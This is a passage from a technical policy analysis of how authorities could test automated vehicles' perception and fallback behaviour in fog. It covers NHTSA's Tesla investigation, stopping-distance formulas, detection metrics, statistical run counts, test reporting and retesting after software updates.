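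Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes and on false detections. The answers to questions 7 and 8 were still due on 12 August.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall over this alleged defect, of the investigation being closed, or of Tesla's answers to questions 7 and 8. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article published on the Chinese site Sina on 5 December, still treats the investigation as unresolved.

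The figures may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, partly because competitors could use them to improve their own technology. This is a fair reason to withhold source code and training data, but a much weaker one to withhold the distance at which a car detects a pedestrian in fog, which a competitor could measure by buying the car and renting a fog hall.

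### Testing an ADS before approval

The same investigation has extended to an ADS. In May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how it planned to evaluate the vehicles for its driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas. FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla's Austin 'Robotaxi' plan raises questions from U.S. safety agency* reports that the main concerns were driving without supervision and driving in reduced visibility. Tesla later answered a follow-up email. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response, so no public version is available.

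A driver assistance system mainly needs to warn an attentive driver early enough, whereas an automated driving system (ADS) must handle every step itself, from noticing that its perception has degraded to reaching a safe state. The EU already requires driverless vehicles to recognise the limits of their operational design domain (ODD), but does not specify how quickly they must do so. An authority could turn NHTSA's questions into a test by having the manufacturer declare the vehicle's response times and detection distances in advance, then checking them.

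For a vehicle with a declared minimum visibility of 200 m, the runs might be:

| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clear air, empty road | False alarms |
| Clear air, steam beside the road | False alarms from something that resembles fog |
| Fog with 220 m visibility | Whether the vehicle keeps driving, at a suitable speed |
| Sudden fog with 50 m visibility, empty road | Recognition without any object to detect |
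| The same fog with a stopped black car in it | Whether the fallback starts early enough |
| Fog thickening slowly from 300 to 50 m | The visibility at which the vehicle responds |
| Strong glare, dry road | Recognition when mainly the cameras are affected |
| Fog that clears briefly during the stop | Whether the vehicle resumes too early |

Comparing the two runs in sudden fog helps show what the vehicle is responding to. If it slows down on the empty road as well as when there is a car in the fog, it has recognised the fog. If it slows down only when there is a car, it is probably reacting to the car and could fail with a target that is harder to detect, such as a pedestrian.

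The authority should use the declared training data to choose additional runs, such as one in dust if the manufacturer trained its visibility monitor on very few images of it.

Fog halls are too short to run these tests at motorway speed. Testers can instead measure how long the vehicle takes to recognise real fog at low speed, then drive at full speed on an open track and feed recorded or simulated fog into the sensor data to trigger the fallback. This assumes that recognition takes equally long at both speeds, which may be wrong if the software compares successive images. A few runs in natural fog would test the assumption, though the team might have to wait weeks for suitable weather.

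Where the vehicle ends up matters as much as how quickly it responds. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether a perception problem played any part, but the crashes show that a stationary car is not necessarily safe. If a vehicle stops in its lane in fog, the next driver may not see it in time. Driving on slowly to the hard shoulder could be safer if the vehicle can still stop within the distance it can see.

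A pass should therefore depend on where the vehicle stops, whether it switches on its hazard lights, and how it would have affected traffic behind it. The tester can include a following car in simulation or a soft dummy car on the track. Some runs should start in the middle lane, since a vehicle that starts beside the hard shoulder has a much easier task.

If the manufacturer declares that its system cannot recognise a certain condition, the authority could require another safeguard, such as a weather service that keeps driverless taxis off desert roads when strong winds are likely to raise dust. The authority would then have to test that safeguard too, including what happens when a dust cloud appears that the service did not forecast. If no other safeguard works and the condition is reasonably likely on the roads in question, the authority should refuse approval for those roads.

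## Measures, pass criteria and the number of tests needed

When a vehicle detects fog, how much it needs to slow down depends on how far away it can detect a pedestrian or a stopped car. A score such as average precision does not give that distance, so an authority has to convert detection results into a speed, decide what counts as a pass, and work out how many runs it needs to rule out luck.

### From detection distance to speed

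To stop in front of a stationary obstacle, a vehicle has to detect it at a distance of at least

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the time from detection to braking and a the deceleration. The table assumes t = 0.5 s and a plausible deceleration for each surface.

| Speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) | Snow (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 11 m | 22 m |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 36 m | 78 m |
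| 80 km/h | 46 m | 60 m | 135 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 91 m | 207 m |

An authority can also use the formula in reverse. If a system detects pedestrians at 60 m in a certain fog, its highest safe speed on a wet road is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a × t = √(6.25 + 600) − 2.5 = 22.1 m/s

or just under 80 km/h. A manufacturer with a poor result could therefore lower the vehicle's speed in fog instead of improving its sensors. This is a legitimate solution on a city street, but a car crawling along a motorway at 40 km/h endangers itself and the traffic behind it.

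Narrowly missing the requirement should count as a failure, because a braking vehicle loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At 80 km/h on a wet road, a vehicle that detects a pedestrian at 45 m instead of 60 m still hits them at 45 km/h.

The result also depends on the reaction time t, which the tester should measure. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles in California, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds. At t = 0.9 s, the highest safe speed for a 60 m detection distance falls from 80 to 73 km/h. At ten frames per second, software that waits for four consecutive detections before acting on an object adds 0.3 seconds to t, or 8 m of travel at 100 km/h.

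For a crossing pedestrian, the detector also has to cover the area beside the vehicle's path. A car at 60 km/h travels the required 36 m in 2.2 seconds, and a person walking at 5 km/h moves 3 m in that time. The pedestrian may therefore still be on the pavement when the vehicle has to detect them and predict that they will cross.

The motorway system from the earlier examples may drive at 110 km/h when it is not raining and visibility is at least 200 m. If fog has left the road damp, the vehicle needs to detect a stopped car at 109 m. The lidar in the earlier calculation had a range of 150 m in clear air but only about 60 m in such fog. Unless the camera or radar can reliably detect the car beyond that range, the manufacturer would have to lower the speed limit in fog to just under 80 km/h.

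### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Good for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Comparing detectors on the same data | Which objects the detector missed, and for how long |
| Retained performance | Finding the condition that harms a detector most | How good the detector was in clear conditions |
| Detection range at a stated reliability | Setting a speed for each condition | False alarms, and targets outside the test |
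| Misses weighted by danger | Finding errors worth investigating | Any danger that the weighting formula ignores |
| Collisions and near misses | Checking the whole vehicle | Why the vehicle passed or failed |

Recall and average precision treat all objects alike. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) points out that software that detects two of four vehicles has the same recall whichever two it finds. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a junction whose software missed one vehicle coming from the left, and the two collided. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Their own safety score, which gives the most dangerous object sixteen times the weight of an ordinary one, fell from 0.74 to 0.04. They used a statistical imitation of a detector, so the example shows the weakness of F1 but not how often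 real detectors make such errors.

Detection scores also do not account for the order of the frames, a weakness that *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) tries to correct. Suppose two detectors, running at ten frames per second, each find the car ahead in 90 of 100 frames, giving both a recall of 0.90. One misses ten scattered frames, which tracking software can easily fill in. The other misses ten in a row, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 28 m.

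The length of a gap in detection can determine whether the vehicle crashes. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway runs in which the car ahead temporarily disappeared from perception. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A test report should therefore state the longest gap in detection as well as the share of frames missed.

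Weighting misses by danger addresses part of the problem. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) bases the weight on an object's distance, how close it will come and how soon. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake for the missed object. For a stationary object at distance R, this is the detection-distance formula solved for a:

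a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

If a vehicle at 60 km/h reacts in 0.3 seconds, as they assume, it would need to brake at 1.9 m/s² for an object 80 m away, 4.0 m/s² at 40 m and 9.3 m/s² at 20 m. They classify a miss as safe if the required braking is below 2 m/s² and critical if it is 4 m/s² or more. On snow, where a vehicle may manage only 2 m/s², many misses between these thresholds would also be critical, so an authority should adjust the thresholds to the road surface.

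Kaul and colleagues applied this and two related measures, for false alarms and for steering, to three detectors on two datasets. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the measures' thresholds. For cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion, which uses camera and lidar, produced far fewer critical false alarms than the lidar-based AB3DMOT (454 against 4,816) but more critical misses (919 against 696). All the detectors were run at the same confidence threshold, and the ranking might change at another. The method also ignores lanes, and about 90% of the critical missed cars were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors to investigate, not for certification.

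Collisions are the most direct measure of safety, but counting them discards information. A vehicle that stops 20 cm from the dummy gets the same result as one that stops 20 m away, although the first would probably have failed in slightly denser fog. The tester should record the remaining distance, or the impact speed if the vehicle hits the dummy.

The most useful measure of perception in bad weather is probably detection range at a stated reliability, for example the greatest distance from which the system detects a specified pedestrian dummy, and keeps detecting it, in 99% of runs. This range converts directly into a speed, but it needs many runs and a separate test for false alarms.

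### How well scores predict driving

Detection scores would be a useful substitute for track tests if they predicted crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure this relationship, in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector, took two versions of each, and used each of the 16 to drive the same simulated car along 36 routes in CARLA.

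| Measure | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with near objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 |

These correlations are strong, and calculating the scores took four minutes per detector instead of three days of simulated driving. The last two measures compare the path planned from the detections with the path planned from perfect information. They predicted collisions less well than average precision did, although they seem more closely related to safety.

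The result supports using average precision to reject weak detectors early, but it is much weaker support for using a score as a pass criterion. All 16 detectors fed the same planner, which also received lane and traffic-light states directly from the simulator. The researchers averaged each detector's results over all routes, so the study gives no separate correlation for fog or a failed sensor. The correlation may also be weaker among good detectors alone.

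Evidence for end-to-end systems is more mixed. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores from recorded drives with scores from closed-loop driving in CARLA. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path did not correlate significantly with driving quality (rank correlation −0.36, where −1 would be ideal). A newer composite score, which includes collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Its collision component alone had a correlation of 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found poor correlations for standard measures, and a correlation of 0.69 for the best new one.

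Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a simple network matched the best systems at predicting the path the human driver took on nuScenes, although it was given only the car's own speed and acceleration. The network received no data about the road, so fog would not have reduced its score.

Even the driving score that researchers try to predict in these studies is a poor measure of safety in fog. Under one CARLA scoring system, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50 and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two penalties for slow driving lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49), so a vehicle that sensibly slows down in fog could score worse than one that keeps its speed and hits someone.

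The size of an improvement can also depend on the measure used. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a method that adapts a driving model to new conditions while it runs. Across six models in severe synthetic fog, the method recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but removed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. With altered brightness, it recovered 24.7% of the lost path accuracy and removed 32.2% of the increase in collisions. The authority should fix the measure before the test so that a manufacturer cannot pick the more flattering one afterwards.

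Once a measure is fixed, developers will optimise for it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines how a system can gain points on a driving benchmark without driving better. Simple physical outcomes, such as whether the vehicle hit a test dummy and at what speed, are harder to exploit than a composite score with adjustable weights.

### Absolute and relative criteria

An absolute criterion sets a fixed result, such as stopping for a pedestrian at 60 km/h. Its main advantage is that the result means the same for every vehicle, but it depends on assumptions about the road. In the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, the limits for turning across traffic assume a dry road in proper condition, while those for cut-ins apply in any weather. An authority can avoid this inconsistency by setting a formula instead of a distance. The vehicle would have to detect the target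 from at least v × t + v² / (2a) away, where v is its speed, t is its measured reaction time and a is the deceleration that the surface allows.

A relative criterion limits how much performance a vehicle may lose compared with clear conditions. It looks fair, since every manufacturer competes against its own baseline, but it can pass the wrong vehicle. Suppose that two vehicles drive at 100 km/h on a wet road, where they need to detect a pedestrian at 91 m:

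| | Clear air | Fog | Loss | Far enough in fog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 200 m | 100 m | 50% | Yes |
| Vehicle B | 70 m | 65 m | 7% | No |

If the maximum allowed loss were 20%, the authority would reject A and approve B, although B cannot stop in time even in clear air. A manufacturer could also improve its result by making clear-weather performance worse.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) compares driving models by how much their collision rate rises when their sensor data are corrupted. OpenEMMA scores below 100% on this measure, which makes it look exceptionally robust. *RoboDriveVLM* attributes the score to OpenEMMA's collision rate on clean data, which was already so high that corruption could hardly make it worse.

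Relative loss should not determine whether a vehicle passes, but it is still useful for diagnosis. If the vehicle's detection range drops by 60% in rain and 10% in fog, engineers know to investigate the rain performance first.

### The competent and careful driver in fog

The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The European Commission's rules similarly define unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the state of the art and the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles.

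The comparison is appealing because it adjusts to the weather. Nobody expects a careful driver to do 130 km/h in dense fog. But somebody has to decide what that driver would do. Suppose that visibility is 50 m, the road is wet, and a careful driver always chooses a speed that allows them to stop for a pedestrian. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the speed depends on two assumptions:

| Driver sees the pedestrian at | Reaction time 1.15 s | Reaction time 2 s |
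|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 62 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 25 m | 40 km/h | 31 km/h |

Visibility is defined as the distance at which a dark object can be seen against the sky. A pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark road has less contrast than that, so the lower row may be closer to the truth. All four speeds are defensible, and the highest is twice the lowest. One could also argue for a higher speed than any of them on a motorway, because driving at 31 km/h among lorries doing 80 km/h is not careful driving.

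Data on real drivers do not settle the question, because their average speed in fog may not be what a careful driver would choose. The most careful drivers may have postponed their trips and so be missing from the data.

UN Regulation No. 157 contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver, which authorities can use to decide whether a human could have prevented a crash. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from the United States in which one car cut in ahead of another. They replaced the human driver with each model in simulation and compared the results.

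| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not respond | 4 | 0 |

The first model takes 1.15 seconds to react and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The second rates risk on a sliding scale and brakes in proportion to it. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first is not competent enough and the second is too cautious.

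Their comparison is slightly biased against the first model, because they used only near-crashes, in which the human driver had by definition avoided the collision. An average driver might also have crashed in a few of these situations. But the two models' results differ so much that they cannot both represent the same standard. The models may do better when the car ahead is already in the same lane, since Olleja and colleagues note that cut-ins are harder to model. But neither is ready for use in fog, because the study describes no term for visibility in either model, and the first brakes at 7.6 m/s², which is unrealistic on most wet roads.

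Under the draft UN guidance, a manufacturer may use an approach based on a reference driver, one based on behaviour, or a combination, and no single approach is presumed better, according to a summary of the proposed text from UNECE. Data on driver populations would need to be selected and interpreted appropriately. Britain had suggested naming the two approaches in a UNECE workshop paper of 31 May 2026. A behaviour-based approach would presumably list what a careful driver does, such as keeping to a speed at which the vehicle can stop within the distance visible ahead.

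This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both shuttles and lorries, but in fog it lets each manufacturer choose a row and column in the table of speeds above. An authority could limit this choice by publishing the sight distance and reaction time it considers careful at each visibility. The human standard would then set the highest acceptable speed, and the detection-distance formula would show whether the vehicle can stop in time from that speed.

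### How many runs

Suppose that a vehicle passes 20 fog runs out of 20. This is encouraging, but a vehicle that fails in 10% of such runs would still have a 12% chance of the same result. The number of runs needed follows from the chance that a bad system passes by luck. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

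Zero failures in n runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Allowing one failure requires more runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

At ten minutes per run, 299 runs take 50 hours of track time for a single condition.

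The plan that allows no failures needs fewer runs but is more likely to reject good systems. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. If the authority plans 473 runs and allows one failure, the chance of wrongly rejecting this vehicle drops to 8%.

The authority has to choose the plan before testing starts. If it begins with 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only when a failure occurs, a vehicle with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more.

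A failure rate of 1% per run is also not a high standard. If a vehicle encounters a stopped car in fog once per 10,000 hours of driving and fails to stop 1% of the time, it crashes this way once per million hours. If every such crash were fatal, the death rate from this situation alone would be ten times the European Commission's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours. Showing directly that a vehicle meets that figure would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Track tests can rule out serious weaknesses in each condition but cannot establish the overall risk.

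### Frames, repeated runs and separate conditions

Each of the 299 clean results has to come from a separate run, because the video frames within a run are too similar to count as separate tests. A 30-second approach at ten frames per second produces 300 frames, but they all show the same pedestrian in the same fog against the same background, so if the software detects the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Misses also come in groups. In one nuScenes scene, Kaul and colleagues found that BEVFusion missed a car directly ahead for 38 consecutive frames, or about 19 seconds, which counts as one failure.

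A standard correction for grouped data gives the number of independent results that the frames are worth:

effective number = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per run and r is the correlation between frames in the same run. Twenty runs of 300 frames make 6,000 frames. If r is 0.9, these frames provide as much information as 22 independent results. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 13%, compared with 0.05% for 6,000 independent results.

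Whole runs can also depend on one another. Repeating exactly the same run 299 times shows mainly that the vehicle behaves consistently with that dummy in that spot. The tester should vary the target's clothing, position and speed, drawing the values at random from published ranges. The runs should also be spread over several days and fillings of the fog hall, because runs in one morning share the same droplets and sensor temperature.

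Each condition needs its own limit on the failure rate. Suppose that a manufacturer reports 300 runs without a failure, 290 in clear weather and 10 in dense fog. At 95% confidence, the 300 runs together suggest a failure rate below 1%, but the ten fog runs only show that the rate in fog is below 26%.

Testing ten conditions against separate limits, with 299 runs each, takes 2,990 runs, or about 500 hours. It also gives a vehicle more chances to pass a test by luck. A vehicle that fails in 1% of runs in all ten conditions has a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten tests. To be 95% confident in all ten limits together, the authority would need 528 clean runs per condition. Separate limits are an even greater problem for good systems, since the vehicle with a failure rate of 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of completing all 2,990 runs without a failure.

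A strict limit for every condition is therefore impractical on a track. A more realistic plan is to require 29 varied clean runs in each of the ten conditions. This rules out failure rates above 10% and takes about 48 hours in total. A vehicle with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all ten tests 75% of the time. The authority would then need other evidence to lower the limit from 10% to 1%.

### Getting more from fewer track runs

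The cheapest extra evidence comes from measuring distances instead of only counting passes. Suppose that in 30 runs on a wet road, the vehicle detects the pedestrian at 90 m on average, with a standard deviation of 8 m. If the distances follow a normal distribution, statistical tables give a factor of 3.06 for this number of runs. The tester can then be 95% confident that the vehicle detects the pedestrian beyond

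90 − 3.06 × 8 = 65.5 m

in at least 99% of runs. This is enough for 80 km/h, with a tenth of the runs that counting would need. But the saving depends on the assumption about the distribution, and the 30 runs reveal almost nothing about its extreme end. If the software occasionally fails to detect the pedestrian at all, the calculation is wrong. It is best suited to gradual effects such as fog, and it is unsuitable for intermittent faults.

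Simulated runs can also count towards the total if the authority gives each one less weight than a real run. For example, if a manufacturer completes 1,000 simulated fog runs without a failure and the authority counts each as a fifth of a track run, they equal 200 failure-free track runs. The vehicle then needs 99 more on the track to reach 299. Results from an earlier version of the same vehicle could receive partial credit in the same way.

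Setting the weight requires judgement, and manufacturers will argue for a high one. Matched tests on the track and in simulation can partly inform the choice. In the earlier invented example, the simulation missed four of the vehicle's 14 track failures. With so few failures, the true share missed could easily be half, which is a reason for caution. The authority should set the weight separately for each condition, before the track runs begin. It should also cap the total credit so that a manufacturer cannot replace the track test entirely by running the simulation overnight.

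Sensor failures need less of this caution, because a test bench can reproduce a dead camera almost exactly. At 20 seconds per run, 2,995 runs take about 17 hours, so an authority can reasonably demand a failure rate below 0.1% for the software's response to a dead camera.

In fog, by contrast, the credit depends on whether the simulation includes everything that matters. If the real vehicle fails on the track in a way the simulation did not predict, the authority should cancel the credit for that condition and require the full number of track runs.

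## Reporting results and keeping them valid

A result of 29 fog runs without a failure means little unless the laboratory also states how many runs it discarded, how dense the fog was and which software the vehicle ran. Another laboratory needs these details to repeat the test, and an authority needs them to judge the result. The result may not hold after the next software update, which could change how the vehicle perceives fog.

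### What another laboratory needs to know

The report should identify the vehicle and the version of each of its units, including the camera's firmware and the driving software. A firmware update that changes the camera's exposure setting could change every result in low sun. The laboratory should also measure each sensor's angle and clock offset before and after the tests. If the lidar's yaw error is 0.1° before the first run and 0.4° after the last, some of the fog runs also tested misalignment, and the laboratory can't identify which runs those were.

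The report should then describe the setup, including the vehicle's load, the wetness of the road, the target's clothing and the position of every instrument. It should give the weather values measured in each run next to the levels in the test plan. It should also include the raw rain readings along the path, because the equivalent rainfall proposed by Xia and colleagues is open to dispute.

A single figure for how evenly the rain falls is not enough either. One common measure, the Christiansen uniformity coefficient, ignores whether a reading is above or below the mean and counts only the size of the difference:

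uniformity = 1 − (sum of differences from the mean) / (sum of readings)

The wettest of the six paths described earlier gets 2.5 times as much rain as the driest, yet the coefficient for their average intensities is 76%, which sounds fairly even. Xia and colleagues note that the coefficient can hide local differences, which a map of the readings would show.

The laboratory should list every run it started and give a reason for each one it discarded. Valid reasons include a jammed dummy or fog that drifts out of the permitted range. If the vehicle's software crashes, the laboratory should count the run, because the crash is a result. Ideally, the laboratory writes the exclusion rules before the test and has someone who does not know the outcome apply them.

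Each failure needs its own entry, with the measured condition, the detection distance, the impact speed and a link to the recorded sensor data. The laboratory should also repeat the failed run several times, especially for end-to-end models, whose behaviour can be hard to reproduce. A failure still counts even if the vehicle then succeeds nine times in the same setup, because the vehicle probably has an intermittent weakness.

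### What the EU documents already ask for

The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles include a model test report. It has entries for each test's objective, conditions, measured quantities and instruments, acceptance criteria, results and comparison with the manufacturer's documents. Testers must also explain their choice of scenarios and record the parameters so that others can repeat the setup.

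| Item | What the EU documents ask for |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software versions | An identification for each unit |
| Sensor calibration on the day | Only the tolerances for installation |
| Weather as measured | A general entry for conditions and measured quantities |
| Number of runs, exclusions and failures | No separate entries |
| Uncertainty | An entry in the manufacturer's information document, but none in the model test report |
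| Results at each severity level | No entry |

The drafters probably wanted a model report that would suit any test, from lane keeping to parking, but a laboratory could fill in the conditions and results with just "fog" and "passed". The shorter model for the results that the authority attaches to the approval certificate has no section for individual test reports. An authority in another member state that saw only this attachment might learn that the testers had chosen a fog scenario, but not how dense the fog was.

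The rules are stricter for simulation than for physical tests, because the credibility assessment requires traceable results with a stated uncertainty. A simulated fog run could therefore be better documented than a real one in a fog hall. The simplest reform would be to apply the same requirements to physical tests.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, also call for more uniform reporting, with common datasets, measures and evaluation protocols for robustness, though their main subject is security. The Milan fault-injection toolkit's frame-by-frame log is a more practical model. For a track test, the equivalent would be a file with one row per run.

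### A specimen result

This example uses invented figures. A driverless shuttle with a declared minimum visibility of 50 m approaches a pedestrian dummy on a wet road. It drives at 50 km/h at every level and needs about 26 m to stop. The upper limits are at 95% confidence.

| Planned visibility | Measured visibility | Valid runs | Excluded runs | Collisions | Upper limit on collision rate | Shortest detection distance |
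|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Over 2,000 m | 30 | 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 80 m |
| 200 m | 182–221 m | 30 | 1 | 0 | 9.5% | 58 m |
| 100 m | 91–108 m | 30 | 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 37 m |
| 75 m | 66–82 m | 30 | 1 | 1 | 15% | 24 m |
| 50 m | 43–58 m | 30 | 4 | 6 | 36% | 17 m |

The shuttle avoids the dummy in 95% of the 150 valid runs. The five detection distances average 43 m, more than the 26 m the shuttle needs. Neither average shows that the shuttle hits the dummy at up to 35 km/h in a fifth of the runs in the densest fog.

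The manufacturer could also halve the overall collision rate, from 4.7% to 2.3%, without changing the vehicle, by adding another 150 successful runs in clear air. A different shuttle could have the same average with one or two collisions at every level, including in clear air. That shuttle probably has a fault unrelated to weather, whereas the one in the table needs to slow down in fog.

Plotting the results against visibility would show where between 100 m and 75 m the problem starts, and would help the manufacturer fix it. At 50 m visibility, the detection distance is 17 m, so the shuttle should drive slower than 39 km/h to be able to stop in time.

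The measured values matter because some of the runs at the 50 m level took place in fog with a visibility of only 43 m. The manufacturer might object that all six collisions happened outside the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD). A list of individual runs would show whether this is true. Even if it were, the manufacturer would have to explain why the shuttle kept driving at 50 km/h after leaving its ODD. The authority should also ask about the four excluded runs. If they were collisions, the rate at this level would be 10 in 34, or 29%.

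### Who should see the report

The EU rules divide the manufacturer's documents into three parts. A brief information document becomes part of the approval. The authority receives a fuller package and must keep it available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis and validation results, but must let the authority inspect them, for example at its own offices. The certificate comes with a list of documents that are available on request, but doesn't specify who may request them. None of these documents is a public report on how the vehicle performs in fog.

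Publishing results would let a city with foggy winters compare shuttles and choose one that copes with 75 m visibility over one that does not. Consumer choice is a weaker reason to publish, at least for driverless taxis, because passengers rarely choose the vehicle and pedestrians have no say in it. They would benefit mainly from outside scrutiny, since researchers could notice that one laboratory excludes far more runs than the others, or that its fog always seems to be close to the thinnest allowed.

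Security is a better reason to withhold some test details than trade secrecy, which is a weak reason to withhold detection distances, as in the Tesla case. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software read it as 80 km/h. A report that gave the exact angle and brightness of glare that defeat a vehicle's perception could help someone cause such an error deliberately.

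Publishing every failure could also discourage manufacturers from looking for them. A company that runs 5,000 difficult tests and finds 60 failures would look worse than one that runs 50 easy tests and finds none. It would be better to publish only the results of the compulsory tests, which every manufacturer takes at the same severity levels, and keep the results of each company's own tests in the confidential file.

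A reasonable compromise would have two parts:

- **A public summary** would state the software version, the limits of the ODD, the results of the compulsory tests at each severity level, the number of runs and exclusions, and any conditions that the vehicle cannot recognise.
- **A full file** would go to the approval authority, with the raw data, the internal logs and the details of each failure. Other authorities that have to recognise the approval should be able to see it too.

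The authority draws new conditions at random for each vehicle, which limits how much manufacturers can tune their vehicles to the test. It can therefore publish the conditions after each test.

The UN group could settle access to test results when it deals with confidentiality, which it will have to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission proposed confidentiality rules for sharing data from vehicles in service, and Britain listed the limited scope of the UN texts' existing confidentiality provisions as a problem.

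### When results expire

The EU certificate for a manufacturer's safety management system is valid for at most three years. The regulation sets no similar limit for test results, but a result applies only to the version that the laboratory tested.

A unit's identification must change when new software alters a function the regulation covers. It is unclear whether this includes retraining a neural network. A retrained pedestrian detector has the same function, but it may perform better in rain and worse in fog than before. Authorities should therefore treat any retraining of a perception network as a change that requires a new identification.

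Repeating the whole approval after every update would be impractical and could delay improvements such as better detection of blocked cameras. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" instead, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as a way to avoid re-approving model updates. It would regulate how a company handles data, develops and validates models, and controls changes. This would probably catch careless companies, but even a careful company can release an update that performs worse in fog. Good processes could justify shortening the retest after an update, but not skipping it.

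The raw data from the original runs allow a shorter retest. The manufacturer feeds the recordings to the new software and compares its detection distances with the original ones, run by run. If the new software doesn't detect the dummy until the vehicle is 6 m closer to it in the same fog, the authority can require track runs before the update is released. The authority should keep some recordings secret so that the manufacturer can't train the software on them.

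| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained perception model | Recorded runs, then track runs for narrow passes and a random sample |
| New planning or braking software | Stopping and fallback on the track |
| New sensor, mounting position, cover or cleaning system | Every condition that affects that sensor, including blockage and misalignment |
| Wider ODD | Levels inside, at and beyond the new boundary |
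| New region | Conditions that were rare or absent in the old one |
| Serious incident or unexpected trend | The condition involved, at the severity measured on the road |
| Three years without any of these | A used vehicle with worn sensors, at a few levels |

The EU rules are clearer about sensors than about software. The manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to sensing components or how they are installed, and these changes are subject to further assessment. Britain has started to consider whether a supplier could have an automated driving system (ADS) approved separately and sell it to several car makers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British paper says this could avoid repeated assessments but warns that parties might withhold information, and it suggests validating the system in vehicles. This validation is essential for bad weather, because moving a lidar from the roof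 to the bumper exposes it to much more spray, even if the lidar and its software are identical. Results for the software's response to a dead camera would transfer more easily between vehicles.

A new region can invalidate a result without any change to the vehicle. In Helsinki in midwinter, the sun climbs only about 6° above the horizon, so a glare problem that lasts half an hour on a spring morning farther south could last all day. Fog can also be more common. In the earlier example of a system that met the EU's indicative risk figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, fog made up 1% of operating hours. If it made up 5%, the total would be

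0.95 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.355 × 10⁻⁷

and the same system would exceed the figure by more than a third.

The EU certificate lists the areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the vehicle complies with local traffic rules, but has no similar entry for climate. For automated valet parking, the European Commission requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The same requirement would be sensible for other driverless vehicles.

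### How monitoring can correct the tests

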